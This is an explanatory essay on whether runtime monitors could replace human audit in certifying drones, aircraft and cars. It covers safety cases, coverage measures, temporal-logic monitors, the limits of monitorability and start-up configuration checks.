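# Can runtime verification replace human audit in certifying safety-critical autonomous systems?

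## What do auditors and runtime monitors each examine?

A safety-critical autonomous system, such as a drone or driverless car, chooses its own actions with little human supervision, and its failure can kill people or do serious damage. Before it enters service, someone usually has to certify that it is safe enough. Certification rests mostly on human audit, in which people read design documents and code, review test results and examine how the developing organisation works. In runtime verification, a program or circuit called a monitor automatically checks the system's behaviour against precisely stated requirements while the system runs. Monitors check the machine itself rather than paperwork about it, which raises the question of how much of the auditors' work they could take over.

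### Certification and the safety case

Certification is a judgement that deploying a given system in a given setting poses acceptable risk. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) divides certification into claims, evidence and argument. The claims specify the harms and the degree of risk that society will tolerate. The evidence is the results of analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claims.

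In aviation software, the claims and the argument are mostly unwritten. A developer follows a standard (currently DO-178C), doing the work and submitting the evidence it prescribes. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, complains that this leaves the purpose of the evidence unclear. The most critical software must pass a demanding measure of test thoroughness known as MC/DC, but the standard doesn't specify whether a good score supports a claim that the testing was adequate, that the requirements were detailed enough, or that the code contains nothing unintended.

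The alternative is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases began in Britain after inquiries into disasters in the petrochemical industry. Because the argument is written down, a critic can challenge it by raising a defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine a step of the argument if it were true.

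In *Explicate '78*, written at NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the safety case that DO-178C leaves implicit. The argument they recovered is almost entirely about correctness, meaning whether the software meets its requirements. Correct software is safe only if the requirements include everything that safety needs, which a separate safety process has to ensure. They also found many objectives for which neither the standard nor its supporting material explains why meeting them should suffice, so they had to fill in a trivial justification. A runtime monitor also compares behaviour with requirements, so it depends just as heavily on somebody having got the requirements right.

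The amount of evidence a developer must provide depends on the integrity level, the grade of rigour that a standard assigns to a component according to the harm its failure could cause. Cars have four levels, from ASIL A (the least stringent) to ASIL D. Airborne software has five, from Level E, where failure has no effect on safety, to Level A, where it could be catastrophic. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* counts 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. Level A is associated with a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) explains this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, each of those 100 conditions needs a probability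 of about 10⁻⁹ per hour if none is to occur in the fleet's lifetime. Nobody can measure software failure rates anywhere near that low; Rushby puts the practical limit at about 10⁻³. Higher levels instead require more work on the software, in the hope that this leads to fewer failures.

Many autonomous systems never go through certification. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), only 24% of 41 respondents said their system had gone through a certification process, and the standards they named were NASA's, a security configuration guide or an in-house document. The question of replacing human audit applies only to systems that are audited, most clearly aircraft and road vehicles.

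### Review, audit, assessment and independence

The vocabulary part of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines confirmation reviews, audits and assessments, which it collectively calls confirmation measures. In a confirmation review, the reviewer confirms that a work product, such as a document or a set of test results, provides "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to functional safety. An audit examines a process as people actually carry it out and compares it with the objectives of that process. An assessment examines whether a characteristic of the system, or of a part of it, achieves the standard's objectives. The 2018 edition is still the published one, although the Serbian standards body ISS has listed it as due for revision since July 2024.

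For the software that controls a car's brakes, a reviewer reads the hazard analysis and judges whether it is convincing. An auditor checks whether the team followed its plan for logging and approving code changes. An assessor judges whether the braking function has reached the required level of safety. The consultancy 42how notes that Part 2 of the standard requires the assessor to consider the reviewers' and auditors' results.

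Under DO-178C, by contrast, developers meet the verification objectives through reviews, analyses and tests, and must meet some of them "with independence". Rapita Systems explains this as verification by people who did not develop the item, and counts 33 such objectives at Level A, 21 at B, 8 at C and 5 at D. By that definition, a colleague at the same company would qualify. Holloway and Graydon list the independent checks that Level B adds, including whether the high-level software requirements comply with the system requirements, whether the algorithms are accurate, and whether the source code complies with the low-level requirements.

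Designers often split a safety requirement between two redundant parts to lower the ASIL that each part has to meet. ISO 26262 allows this if the parts are independent enough of each other, but the confirmation measures, which people carry out, must still follow the ASIL of the original safety goal.

### What a monitor does

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although the other tanks held plenty of fuel. The two computers responsible for transferring the fuel both had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not put its commands on the data bus. The backup systems did not take over because the computers had not both signalled failure. The crew landed at Amsterdam. Rushby suggests that a monitor could have checked whether the fuel pumps activated at least once per hour.

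A monitor for that property would work in four steps.

1. Observe. Each pump activation reaches the monitor as an event with a time attached. The events received so far form a finite record, the trace.
2. Compare. The monitor checks the trace against the specification, which is the requirement written in a formal language. Engineers normally generate the monitor from the specification automatically.
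3. Give a verdict. If an hour passes with no activation, the verdict is "violated". Until then it is "not yet decided". Other requirements can earn a verdict of "satisfied", and some can never get a final verdict at all.
4. Respond. The system writes a log entry, warns the crew or switches to another computer.

The first step requires more judgment than it appears to. The faulty computer was calculating the right commands, but they never reached the pumps. A monitor reading those commands inside the computer would have detected nothing wrong for the whole flight, so someone had to think of attaching it to the pumps. Monitoring the computers' own low-level requirements would not have helped either, since Rushby traces the problem to faults in those requirements.

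Responding to a fault is harder still. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. A monitor can detect this, but it can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether, or keep driving only in less hazardous conditions. A bad response can also be worse than the fault. On 12 May 1997, the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 received a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second. Its built-in check treated the rate as implausible and triggered a reset. The rate was real, and the reset blanked the displays while the pilots were recovering from a major upset.

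Engineers use monitors both before and after release. Before release, runtime verification is a form of testing in which a monitor checks each test run, so a person doesn't have to compare outputs with expected results. After release, the monitor stays on board and keeps checking the system. Only testing can catch a fault before it endangers anyone, but it misses situations that no tester thought of, which a monitor can still catch after release.

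For certification, a person weighs the evidence that either use produces. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), a paper on the monitor generator Copilot, treats the monitors of a safety-critical system as part of its safety case. The project's long-term aim is to automatically generate formal evidence that is "convincing to human auditors". That evidence is about the monitor itself, which needs its own argument for trust, much like any tool whose output is to replace human checking.

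A generated monitor is only as independent as its specification, even if generating it is separate from the system's development. If an engineer misunderstands a requirement and writes that misunderstanding into both the code and the specification, the monitor will not detect the error.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

People often treat whether monitors can match auditors as a question about coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines coverage as the extent to which a verification activity has satisfied its objectives. This definition doesn't specify the objectives, and three of them are easy to confuse.

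The most modest measure of coverage is the share of requirements that have a test or a monitor. If 45 of a drone's 50 written requirements have one, coverage is 90%. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against reading much into such a figure, because the written requirements may be incomplete or too coarse to specify everything the code does, and tests based on requirements cannot confirm that the code does nothing else. The problem is worse for autonomous systems. People expect a human driver to act reasonably, and Leahy and colleagues think it very difficult to turn "reasonable" into a set of requirements. A monitor performs verification, which means checking whether the implementation meets the specification. A reviewer can do that and also perform validation, which means checking whether the specification expresses what people intended.

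Coverage can also mean the share of possible behaviours checked, but checking all of them quickly becomes infeasible. If one decision in the code depends on n true-or-false inputs, testing every combination takes 2ⁿ tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report logical expressions with more than 36 conditions in real Level A avionics, and they set the case of 36 inputs as an exercise. Testing that single decision would take 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, tests, which would last nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second.

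Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the compromise that aviation adopted for Level A. Testers must show that each condition can independently change the outcome of the decision. For "A or B", three tests are enough: A true with B false, A false with B true, and both false. Changing only A between the first and third tests flips the result, as does changing only B between the second and third. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so one with 36 inputs needs at least 37. MC/DC measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code's structure, which is a fairly distant proxy for its behaviour. When it reveals a gap, someone has to work out why. NASA's software engineering handbook lists several possible explanations, including a missing test and a missing requirement, where the unexercised code does something essential that nobody wrote down.

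Under this second meaning, a monitor in service checks every behaviour that occurs, as far as its sensors and specification reach, but none that has not yet occurred. Whether that is better or worse than testing depends on the purpose. Monitoring provides little evidence before release, because a few thousand hours of traces are a tiny sample of what a driverless car may meet, but it protects rather well in service, because nobody has to predict the situation in advance. Rushby similarly argues that analysts at design time must anticipate every possible future state of the system, while runtime analysis need only consider the states reachable from the present one.

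The third meaning is the share of the safety case's claims that the evidence supports. It matters most for certification and is the hardest to quantify. Some claims are about behaviour, and monitors can provide direct evidence about those. Others are about whether the team kept its configuration under control, or whether the requirements faithfully refined what the aircraft needs. Holloway and Graydon give the example of an argument that all identified hazards have been eliminated, which assumes that people identified all the credible hazards. No event in a trace corresponds to that assumption. A monitor may well catch a consequence of a forgotten hazard, but only if some other requirement happens to forbid it.

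| Meaning of coverage | What human audit looks at | What runtime verification looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements checked | All written requirements, and whether any are missing or wrong | Requirements that someone has formalised and whose signals the monitor can read |
| Share of possible behaviours checked | Whole classes of behaviour, through hazard analysis and samples of test results | The behaviours that occur, in test or in service |
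| Share of safety-case claims supported | Claims about the product, the process and the people's reasoning | Claims and assumptions about observable behaviour |

The entries for human audit describe what auditors are supposed to examine, not how much they find. A fair comparison has to consider how much both auditors and runtime monitors find.

### Rushby's "runtime certification"

The idea of moving part of certification into the running system goes back at least to Rushby's 2007 paper. It arose because certifiers traditionally examine a finished, fixed system, but modern aircraft computers are configured late, by data that divides the machine into partitions and sets the memory, timing and communication channels for each. By 2007 this data could run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake in it can disrupt many functions at once. Testing is also difficult, because there are many possible configurations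 and an individual aircraft may configure itself only once, at installation.

Rushby reasoned that if a system had only one configuration, certifiers would check it directly against the requirements. He therefore proposed mechanising the check and running it when the system loads, so that it has to deal only with the configuration about to be installed. He called this "just-in-time certification" and required that the parts of certification moved to runtime be "automated calculations rather than human judgments".

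The 2008 paper has a second motive, adaptive systems. Flight-control software that tries to keep a badly damaged aircraft in the air has to change its behaviour in ways that no certifier can examine beforehand. Rushby's proposal is to take the properties for monitoring from the safety case. He writes a step of the case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, then the design S provably meets the requirement R. Once the assumptions are written down, a monitor can check some of them in flight. Rushby also proposes monitors for anomalies (departures from the behaviour engineers saw during testing) and for safety properties of the whole system. He expects little benefit from monitoring the requirements of individual software units, because critical software nearly always meets those already.

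In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild excursions after a sensor unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. This is the kind of assumption one would want to monitor, but Rushby concedes that monitoring it directly would not have been feasible, since a system cannot always tell which of its components are broken.

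Rushby admits that the name "runtime certification" is somewhat provocative, but he does not argue that runtime methods should replace assurance before deployment. He reasons that traditional methods work well enough to make accidents rare in the conditions designers anticipated, and that runtime methods are most useful outside those conditions. He also calls certification "ultimately a human judgement" and says that perhaps it should not be reduced to a mechanical process.

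The idea recurs in later work under several names. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists runtime certification alongside dynamic assurance cases and through-life assurance. All three address the concern that a safety argument goes out of date once an autonomous system's operating conditions change. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes combining runtime verification with large language models, and calls for certification frameworks to recognise runtime evidence as a "legitimate complement" to traditional evidence.

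Monitors could complement audits by providing extra evidence that makes a system safer, without reducing auditors' work. The two theses here go further. The strong thesis, replacement, is that a regulator could certify a safety-critical autonomous system on its monitors' output alone, with no reviews, audits or assessments by people, and lose nothing under any of the three meanings of coverage. The weak thesis, partial substitution, is that a monitor's output can replace a person's work on particular checks specified in advance, while people do the rest.

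Rushby's proposal supports only the weak thesis, and his distinction between calculations and judgements is a first guess at how to separate what monitors can check from what auditors must assess. Checking whether a configuration file gives two functions the same block of memory is a calculation, while deciding whether a list of hazards is complete is a judgement. A timing limit is harder to classify because checking that the system meets it is a calculation, but choosing the number of milliseconds may take judgement.

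## How does a runtime monitor reach a verdict, and what can it never decide?

A monitor can only calculate, so somebody first has to turn each requirement into a calculation. Some requirements keep their meaning when this is done, others change slightly, and a few become calculations that no monitor can ever finish.

### From a sentence to a verdict

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) takes an example from C++, where programs can start threads (parts of a program that run alongside the rest) before the objects that coordinate them exist. Its rule is that no thread may start until the program has finished initialising.

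Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- G p: p holds at every step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.

With "spawn" for the start of a thread and "init" for the end of initialisation, the rule becomes

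¬spawn U init

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor has only a finite trace. Bauer and colleagues handle this by considering every way the trace could continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula is true for every infinite continuation, "violated" if it is true for none, and "not yet decided" if it is true for only some. With only two verdicts, a monitor for the threading rule would have to start by either raising a false alarm or reporting success while the program could still break the rule.

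To turn the formula into a monitor, a generator builds one automaton (a machine with a finite number of states) for the runs that satisfy the formula and another for the runs that violate it. In each automaton, it finds the states from which some continuation of the run can still be accepted. It then combines the two automata and merges redundant states. For the threading rule, this leaves three states, one per verdict. Here is a short trace worked by hand.

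| Step | Event | Could the rule still hold? | Could it still fail? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | Yes | Yes | Not yet decided |
| 2 | Neither | Yes | Yes | Not yet decided |
| 3 | spawn | No | Yes | Violated |
| 4 | init | No | Yes | Violated |

The initialisation at step 4 comes too late to change the verdict. If it had come at step 3 instead of the thread, the verdict would have been permanently "satisfied", and monitoring could have stopped there. If the generator is correct, this kind of monitor gives its verdict at the first step where the trace determines it. In the worst case, however, the monitor's number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The implementation by Bauer and colleagues avoids part of that growth by computing combined states only when the trace reaches them.

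Requirements for aircraft and cars tend to involve quantities as well as events, so engineers often express them in a stream language. A stream is a sequence of values over time, such as successive temperature readings. The engineer writes equations that compute new streams from the incoming ones, ending with a true-or-false stream that triggers an alarm or some other response. Two such languages are Copilot, which generates C code, and RTLola, which can produce C, Rust or a hardware circuit.

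The Copilot paper, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, uses a thermostat as an example. The thermostat averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. The generated code stores only those five values, so its memory use never grows. If all five start at 19.5 °C, a reading of 38.2 °C raises the average to 23.2 °C, which turns the heating off. A reading of 5.9 °C then lowers the average to 20.5 °C, which is between the two thresholds, so nothing changes.

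Averaging protects the thermostat from a single bad reading, but it delays the response to a real change. If the room suddenly cools from 19.5 °C to 15 °C, the average is still 18.6 °C after one reading and falls below 18 °C only after the second. A delay of one reading hardly matters for a heating system, but it might matter for two aircraft on a collision course.

### A correct alarm can come too late

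The same paper describes a Copilot monitor that warns a drone when it is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft. The monitor takes the other aircraft's horizontal position s and velocity v, both relative to the drone, and calculates when the two will be closest and how far apart they will then be:

t = −(s·v) / |v|²

d = |s + t v|

A horizontal violation occurs if the aircraft are already within a distance D of each other, or if d is at most D and t lies between zero and a time limit T. A similar test covers altitude, and the alarm requires both a horizontal and a vertical violation.

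The paper leaves the thresholds to the user. This example uses D = 1,200 m and T = 35 s, with both aircraft at the same altitude, so the vertical condition always holds. The other aircraft is 2,000 m ahead and closing head-on at 40 m/s, so s = (2000, 0) and v = (−40, 0). This makes s·v = −80,000 and |v|² = 1,600, which gives t = 50 s and d = 0. The aircraft will collide in 50 seconds, but there is no alarm yet because 50 s is more than T and 2,000 m is more than D. The alarm condition first holds 15 seconds later, when the aircraft are 1,400 m apart and 35 seconds from collision.

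A real monitor takes longer. If it samples the positions once per second, up to a second can pass before it registers the change. If it waits for three positive samples in a row, so that one faulty reading can't set it off, that adds two more seconds. The alarm may therefore sound as late as 18 seconds into the encounter, when the aircraft are 1,280 m apart. Two seconds later, they are 1,200 m apart and still closing.

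No drone could prevent that. Goodloe, in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, gives a test for whether a planned manoeuvre will keep two aircraft at least D apart:

s·v ≥ ε (√(s·s − D²) / D) det(s, v) and ε det(s, v) ≤ 0

Here v is the relative velocity after the manoeuvre, det(s, v) is s_x v_y − s_y v_x, and ε is 1 or −1 depending on which side the aircraft pass. At 2,000 m, with the closing speed still 40 m/s, the test requires a relative sideways speed of 30 m/s. At 1,400 m it requires 67 m/s, and at 1,280 m 108 m/s, or nearly 390 km/h, reached instantly. The alarm was correct according to its specification but came too late for the aircraft to keep the specified distance.

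The late alarm still came in time to prevent a collision. If the drone starts accelerating sideways at a modest 1 m/s² as soon as the alarm sounds, the aircraft miss each other by about 415 m. But errors in the position data can use up much of that margin. Drones learn the positions of other aircraft largely through ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its own position. The American standard for detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365, requires a second sensor to confirm those broadcasts, because they can be wrong or forged. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues list the errors the standard tolerates when the two sources are compared, which add up to as much as 367 m. Part of that allows for delays at much higher speeds, so the errors should be smaller in a slow encounter. But if the other aircraft were 367 m closer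 than reported, the alarm would come another nine seconds late, and the same manoeuvre would leave a gap of only 230 m.

Raising T would give earlier warnings but also more alarms about aircraft that were going to turn away anyway. Torens and colleagues cite an aviation guideline, ARP6539, which recommends that designers account for both nuisance alarms and the time needed to confirm and react to a fault. The system must also respond safely to an alarm, and Goodloe warns that building a provably safe recovery manoeuvre may be as hard as building the autonomous system it is meant to rescue.

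### What a finite trace can settle

Even a monitor with perfect sensors and no delay could not decide some requirements because of how the three verdicts are defined. Computer scientists classify requirements on that basis.

A safety property states that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The aircraft never come within 1,200 m of each other" is a safety property, because a single approach to 1,100 m violates it whatever happens next. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. "The drone eventually lands" is a liveness property, because the drone could still land however long it has been circling, so no finite trace can refute the claim.

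| Requirement | Can a finite trace show a violation? | Can a finite trace show satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft never come within 1,200 m of each other | Yes | No |
| The drone eventually lands | No | Yes |
| The drone lands within 30 minutes of take-off | Yes | Yes |
| Every request eventually gets an acknowledgement | No | No |

The "No" in the first row matters for certification because a monitor can show that a drone has broken a safety property, but never that the drone will keep it. After ten thousand clean flights, the verdict is still "not yet decided". To conclude from this record that the drone is safe, a certifier needs a further statistical or mathematical argument.

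Many requirements mix safety and liveness. A classic theorem states that every property expressible as a set of runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves it again, with a computer checking each step. The threading rule combines the safety property that no thread starts before initialisation with the liveness property that initialisation eventually finishes. If the program hangs before either event, it violates the liveness property, but the monitor stays at "not yet decided" forever.

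Adding a deadline usually solves the problem. Rushby points out that a liveness property with a deadline becomes a safety property, which is why his fuel-pump rule says "at least once per hour". For drones, a rule that the system must eventually recheck another aircraft's ADS-B position would be impossible to refute, so DO-365 requires a recheck every ten seconds. Torens and colleagues trace this figure to an assumed maximum closing speed of 600 knots, at which two aircraft come about 3.1 km closer in ten seconds. Engineers had to choose the interval that the monitor checks.

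Even this short rule is hard to formalise. The RTLola version by Torens and colleagues runs once every ten seconds and checks that at least one validation arrived in the previous ten. If validations arrive 0.1 and 19.9 seconds after the start, the checks at 10 and 20 seconds each find one, so the monitor raises no alarm despite the 19.8-second gap. At 600 knots, the aircraft would come more than 6 km closer in that time. A monitor that looks back over w seconds and runs every p seconds can miss any gap shorter than w + p. Running the check every second would cut the longest undetected gap to just under 11 seconds, and a timer that restarts at each validation would remove the extra delay. It is unclear which version is right, because "every ten seconds" in the English rule could mean either once in each ten-second period or never more than ten seconds apart.

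The property in the last row of the table is harder to monitor than an ordinary liveness property, because no finite trace settles it either way. In LTL, "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" is G(request → F acknowledgement). After any finite trace, the formula is true if only acknowledgements follow and false if only requests follow. Both futures are always possible, so the verdict is "not yet decided" throughout, and Amjad and colleagues conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for this property. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that has to reach its destination and leave it again infinitely often.

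Researchers call a property monitorable if monitoring it can be useful, but they disagree about how useful it must be. Bauer and colleagues require every finite trace to have some continuation that leads to a verdict. A weaker definition requires only that some finite trace produce one. The property "b happens at the second step, or a happens infinitely often" meets only the weaker definition. If b happens at the second step, the monitor immediately reports "satisfied". If it doesn't, the monitor can never reach a verdict.

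Even under the stricter definition, a monitorable requirement can be violated without the monitor ever detecting it. Bauer and colleagues give the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, which can be read as a rule that a car must either stay in its lane for ever or eventually park, and do nothing but keep its lane or change lanes until then. The rule is monitorable in the strict sense because, until the monitor reaches a verdict, parking would satisfy the rule and leaving the road would break it. But the monitor outputs "not yet decided" for ever both for a car that changes lanes for ever, which breaks the rule, and for one that stays in its lane for ever, which satisfies it. Certification therefore has to consider whether the monitor would detect the violations that matter, as well as whether the requirement is monitorable.

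### What a monitor can prevent

Preventing a violation is harder than detecting one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor that can only stop the system can enforce only safety properties. When a safety property is violated, there is a definite step at which the trace can no longer be repaired, and the monitor can stop the system just before it. The property "the drone eventually lands" has no such step. A monitor that stopped every drone still flying after an hour would also stop drones that were about to land, and a monitor with no time limit would let a drone circle forever.

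A monitor that can also insert and suppress actions can enforce more than this. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes the класс of properties such a monitor can enforce, which includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. If a program fails to acknowledge a request, for instance, the monitor might send the acknowledgement itself. The paper treats this class as an upper limit, however, because a monitor can usually observe some actions that it can't control. For an aircraft, these include most physical events. Software can block a command to the fuel pumps, but it can't suppress a gust of wind or put fuel into an empty tank.

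Recent work on robots shows how much depends on the point at which the monitor intervenes. Many robots run on ROS 2, a software platform in which programs exchange messages. A long task, such as driving across a room, is called an "action". One program sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. The tool ROSMonitoring places monitors between such programs. ROS 2 spreads each action over five message channels, which earlier versions of the tool treated as unrelated. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the tool to link the messages that belong to the same goal.

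They tested the new version on a simulated robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper, whose driving software and arm software knew little about each other. The monitor enforced three rules:

- The robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a compact carrying position.
- It must reject new arm movements while driving.
- It must reject requests to open the gripper while driving.

In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box and had driven two metres when it received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor the gripper stayed closed and the robot drove on.

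All three rules are safety properties, and the monitor enforces them by rejecting a goal before the robot accepts it. After that, the monitor has to request cancellation instead. Blocking the progress messages would leave the robot carrying out the task unobserved. The rules also seem to miss a case in which the robot drives with its arm moving. If the robot accepts an arm movement while standing still, and a request to drive arrives before the arm has left its folded position, the monitor permits each request when it arrives and reports no violation.

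Monitoring also slowed the programs down. Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested thousands of combinations of workload and set-up, using very short calculations as the tasks, and the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. In the largest test, 400 tasks took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. The ratio exaggerates the problem for most robots, because the monitor added only about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action for a single pair of programs in the settings they plotted. That delay is negligible for a drive across a room, but it would be noticeable in a robot that issues many short commands. A real monitor would also be somewhat slower, since the one in these tests approved everything without evaluating any rule.

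### Runs that never happened

All the requirements so far concern a single run, but some that certifiers care about involve comparing runs. Suppose a delivery drone must not reveal its customer's address through the status messages it broadcasts. Finding a leak requires comparing two flights that differ only in the address and checking whether their messages also differ. A monitor on one flight has only one address and one set of messages, and it can't determine whether those messages encode the address, however long it observes that flight.

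A similar problem arises with rules about what a system is able to do. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) considers a rule that allows a system to be capable of either of two actions but not both. A monitor that blocks both actions makes every system comply, but it also restricts a system that could only ever do one of them and so already complied. The monitor cannot tell these systems apart in advance because it "cannot, in principle, look into the computation graph of a system", meaning all the paths that the system's execution could take.

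A reviewer who reads the drone's code may notice something a monitor has had no chance to observe, that the code copies the address into a status message in a branch no flight has yet taken. Model checking, an automatic form of proof, examines every possible run of a mathematical model of the system. Bauer and colleagues note that it needs a precise model, which often has too many states to examine, whereas a monitor examines one run at a time and needs no model. A monitor therefore works even on a component whose insides nobody can inspect. A proof covers only what somebody put into the model, which may leave out worn brakes or faulty wiring.

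However, a monitor needs the right data from the machine. Goodloe reports that getting it was often a significant obstacle in NASA's case studies, sometimes "preventing progress altogether". The hardware may be closed or the data proprietary, and sometimes the engineers had to add sensors or rewrite the specification around what they could observe. Even accessible data can be incomplete. Copilot monitors read the system's memory at intervals, because adding code to report every change could disturb the system's timing and might require recertification. If a monitor samples every 100 milliseconds, it misses a warning flag that is raised for only 40 milliseconds between two samples.

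An ordinary monitor's verdict must hold for every conceivable continuation of the trace, including ones that the system could never produce. A predictive monitor uses a model of the system to rule those out, so it can often reach a verdict earlier. In the threading example, if the model shows that the program can't finish initialising after a certain error, a predictive monitor can report a violation as soon as the error occurs, while an ordinary monitor might wait for ever.

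The well-clear monitor already does this with a crude model that assumes both aircraft keep flying straight at constant speed. If they are flying side by side, 1,300 m apart, the model predicts no conflict and there is no alarm. If one then turns and approaches the other at 40 m/s, the alarm condition holds at once, but they are only 2.5 seconds from the 1,200 m limit. A better model of how aircraft turn might have given more warning, but a wrong one could lead to false alarms or missed conflicts.

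*Watchdogs and Oracles* suggests that large language models could supply the predictions. A model trained on driving logs might learn that a car usually brakes when a pedestrian stands near a crossing, and the monitor could use this to estimate the risk of a violation before it happens. The paper proposes that the monitor discard unreliable predictions and return to ordinary verdicts, but it reports no experiments, and recognising an unreliable prediction in time may be the hardest part. The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are guaranteed to hold for all continuations. A monitor that acts on likely continuations can respond earlier, but its conclusions are only probable.

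A proof can also reduce what a monitor has to check. NASA researchers used a theorem prover to show that manoeuvres which pass Goodloe's separation test keep two aircraft apart, even if both manoeuvre. Because the proof covers all those encounters in advance, the monitor only has to check in flight whether the planned manoeuvre passes the test, which takes a few multiplications and a square root. The test is only for two aircraft, but a reviewer could ask what happens with three before the first flight. With a monitor alone, the question would not arise until a third aircraft appeared.

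## Can runtime checks match human review of configuration and timing?

Monitors have the best chance of replacing human reviewers in checking configuration and timing. Much of the work in both is comparing values, such as an installed version with the approved one or a measured delay with a limit, and a computer can do that far more often than a person can.

### What a configuration reviewer does

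A system's configuration is the exact set of software versions, parameter values, hardware parts and connections that make it up. At certain points in development, the engineers approve one such set as a baseline, which they may then change only through a recorded decision. In a configuration audit, a person compares the baseline with what the factory built.

The auditor picks some units, compares what each one contains with the approved parts list, and looks up every difference in the change records. A difference isn't always an error, since someone may have approved a change without updating the list. Under DO-178C, a conformity review also checks whether the developer can regenerate the program from the archived source code. If not, nobody can be sure that the code on board is the code that people reviewed.

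The parts also have to be compatible with each other. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required airlines to load new software into the six generator control units of certain Boeing 787s. These aircraft also needed new interface software, either beforehand or at the same time, and one group needed new fuel-measurement software. Every program on an aircraft could therefore be an approved version even if the combination was not approved.

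### Checking every unit at every start

An automatic check can do much of this comparison whenever the system starts. It usually relies on a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the number is 256 bits long, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes it. The checking program hashes each installed file and compares the result with the value in the baseline. The manufacturer digitally signs the list of approved values so that nobody can replace both a file and its listed hash without detection.

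Hashing works equally well for the weights of a neural network, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. No reviewer could compare a billion weights by eye. At two bytes each, they occupy 2 GB, which a computer hashing 1 GB per second can process in two seconds. A match shows that these are the approved weights, but not how the network will drive.

Parameters are harder to check because some differ from unit to unit and others change in use. A runtime check can test whether each of these values lies in a permitted range. Suppose a car calculates its speed from the rotation of its wheels, and the permitted wheel radius is 0.25 to 0.40 m. If the wheels measure 0.35 m and the parameter is set to 0.30 m, the value passes, but the car calculates its speed as 86 km/h when it is travelling at 100 km/h. A reviewer with the build record might notice that the parameter doesn't match the wheels.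 A monitor could also find the error by comparing the calculated speed with speed from satellite positioning, but only if an engineer had thought to add that comparison.

In *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform*, Hegerath, Klüner and colleagues (2026) compared ROS 2 with a car software standard from AUTOSAR, a consortium of carmakers and suppliers. Both platforms let a program read its parameters at start-up. AUTOSAR's platform also keeps values the program has learned, whereas ROS 2 loses them at a restart. AUTOSAR's platform therefore needs a check for bad learned values that may survive a restart, and ROS 2 needs one for good values that are lost. ROS 2 can also substitute a default for a missing parameter. This is convenient for a display setting but dangerous for a calibration unique to one machine, because the program keeps running with a plausible but wrong number.

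The last part of the check covers which programs are running and how they are connected. If an update to a ROS 2 system renames the camera's message channel, the obstacle detector may keep listening on the old one, even though both programs are running and both hashes match. A monitor can catch this by comparing the live list of programs, senders and receivers with the approved list. The approved list may depend on what the machine is doing, since a parked car doesn't need its motorway planner. AUTOSAR's platform can start and stop groups of programs according to the operating mode. Standard ROS 2 has no central management of modes, so developers have to define the modes before they can check the system against them.

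The main advantage of a start-up check over human audit is that it covers every unit. If one aircraft in a batch of 20 has a bad configuration and an auditor inspects five, the auditor has a 1 in 4 chance of inspecting the bad one. A start-up check runs on all 20, and it runs again after each repair or update, when the findings of an earlier audit may no longer apply. Some checks have to continue after start-up, because a program can crash and restart, and a hash of a stored file doesn't cover later changes to the copy in memory.

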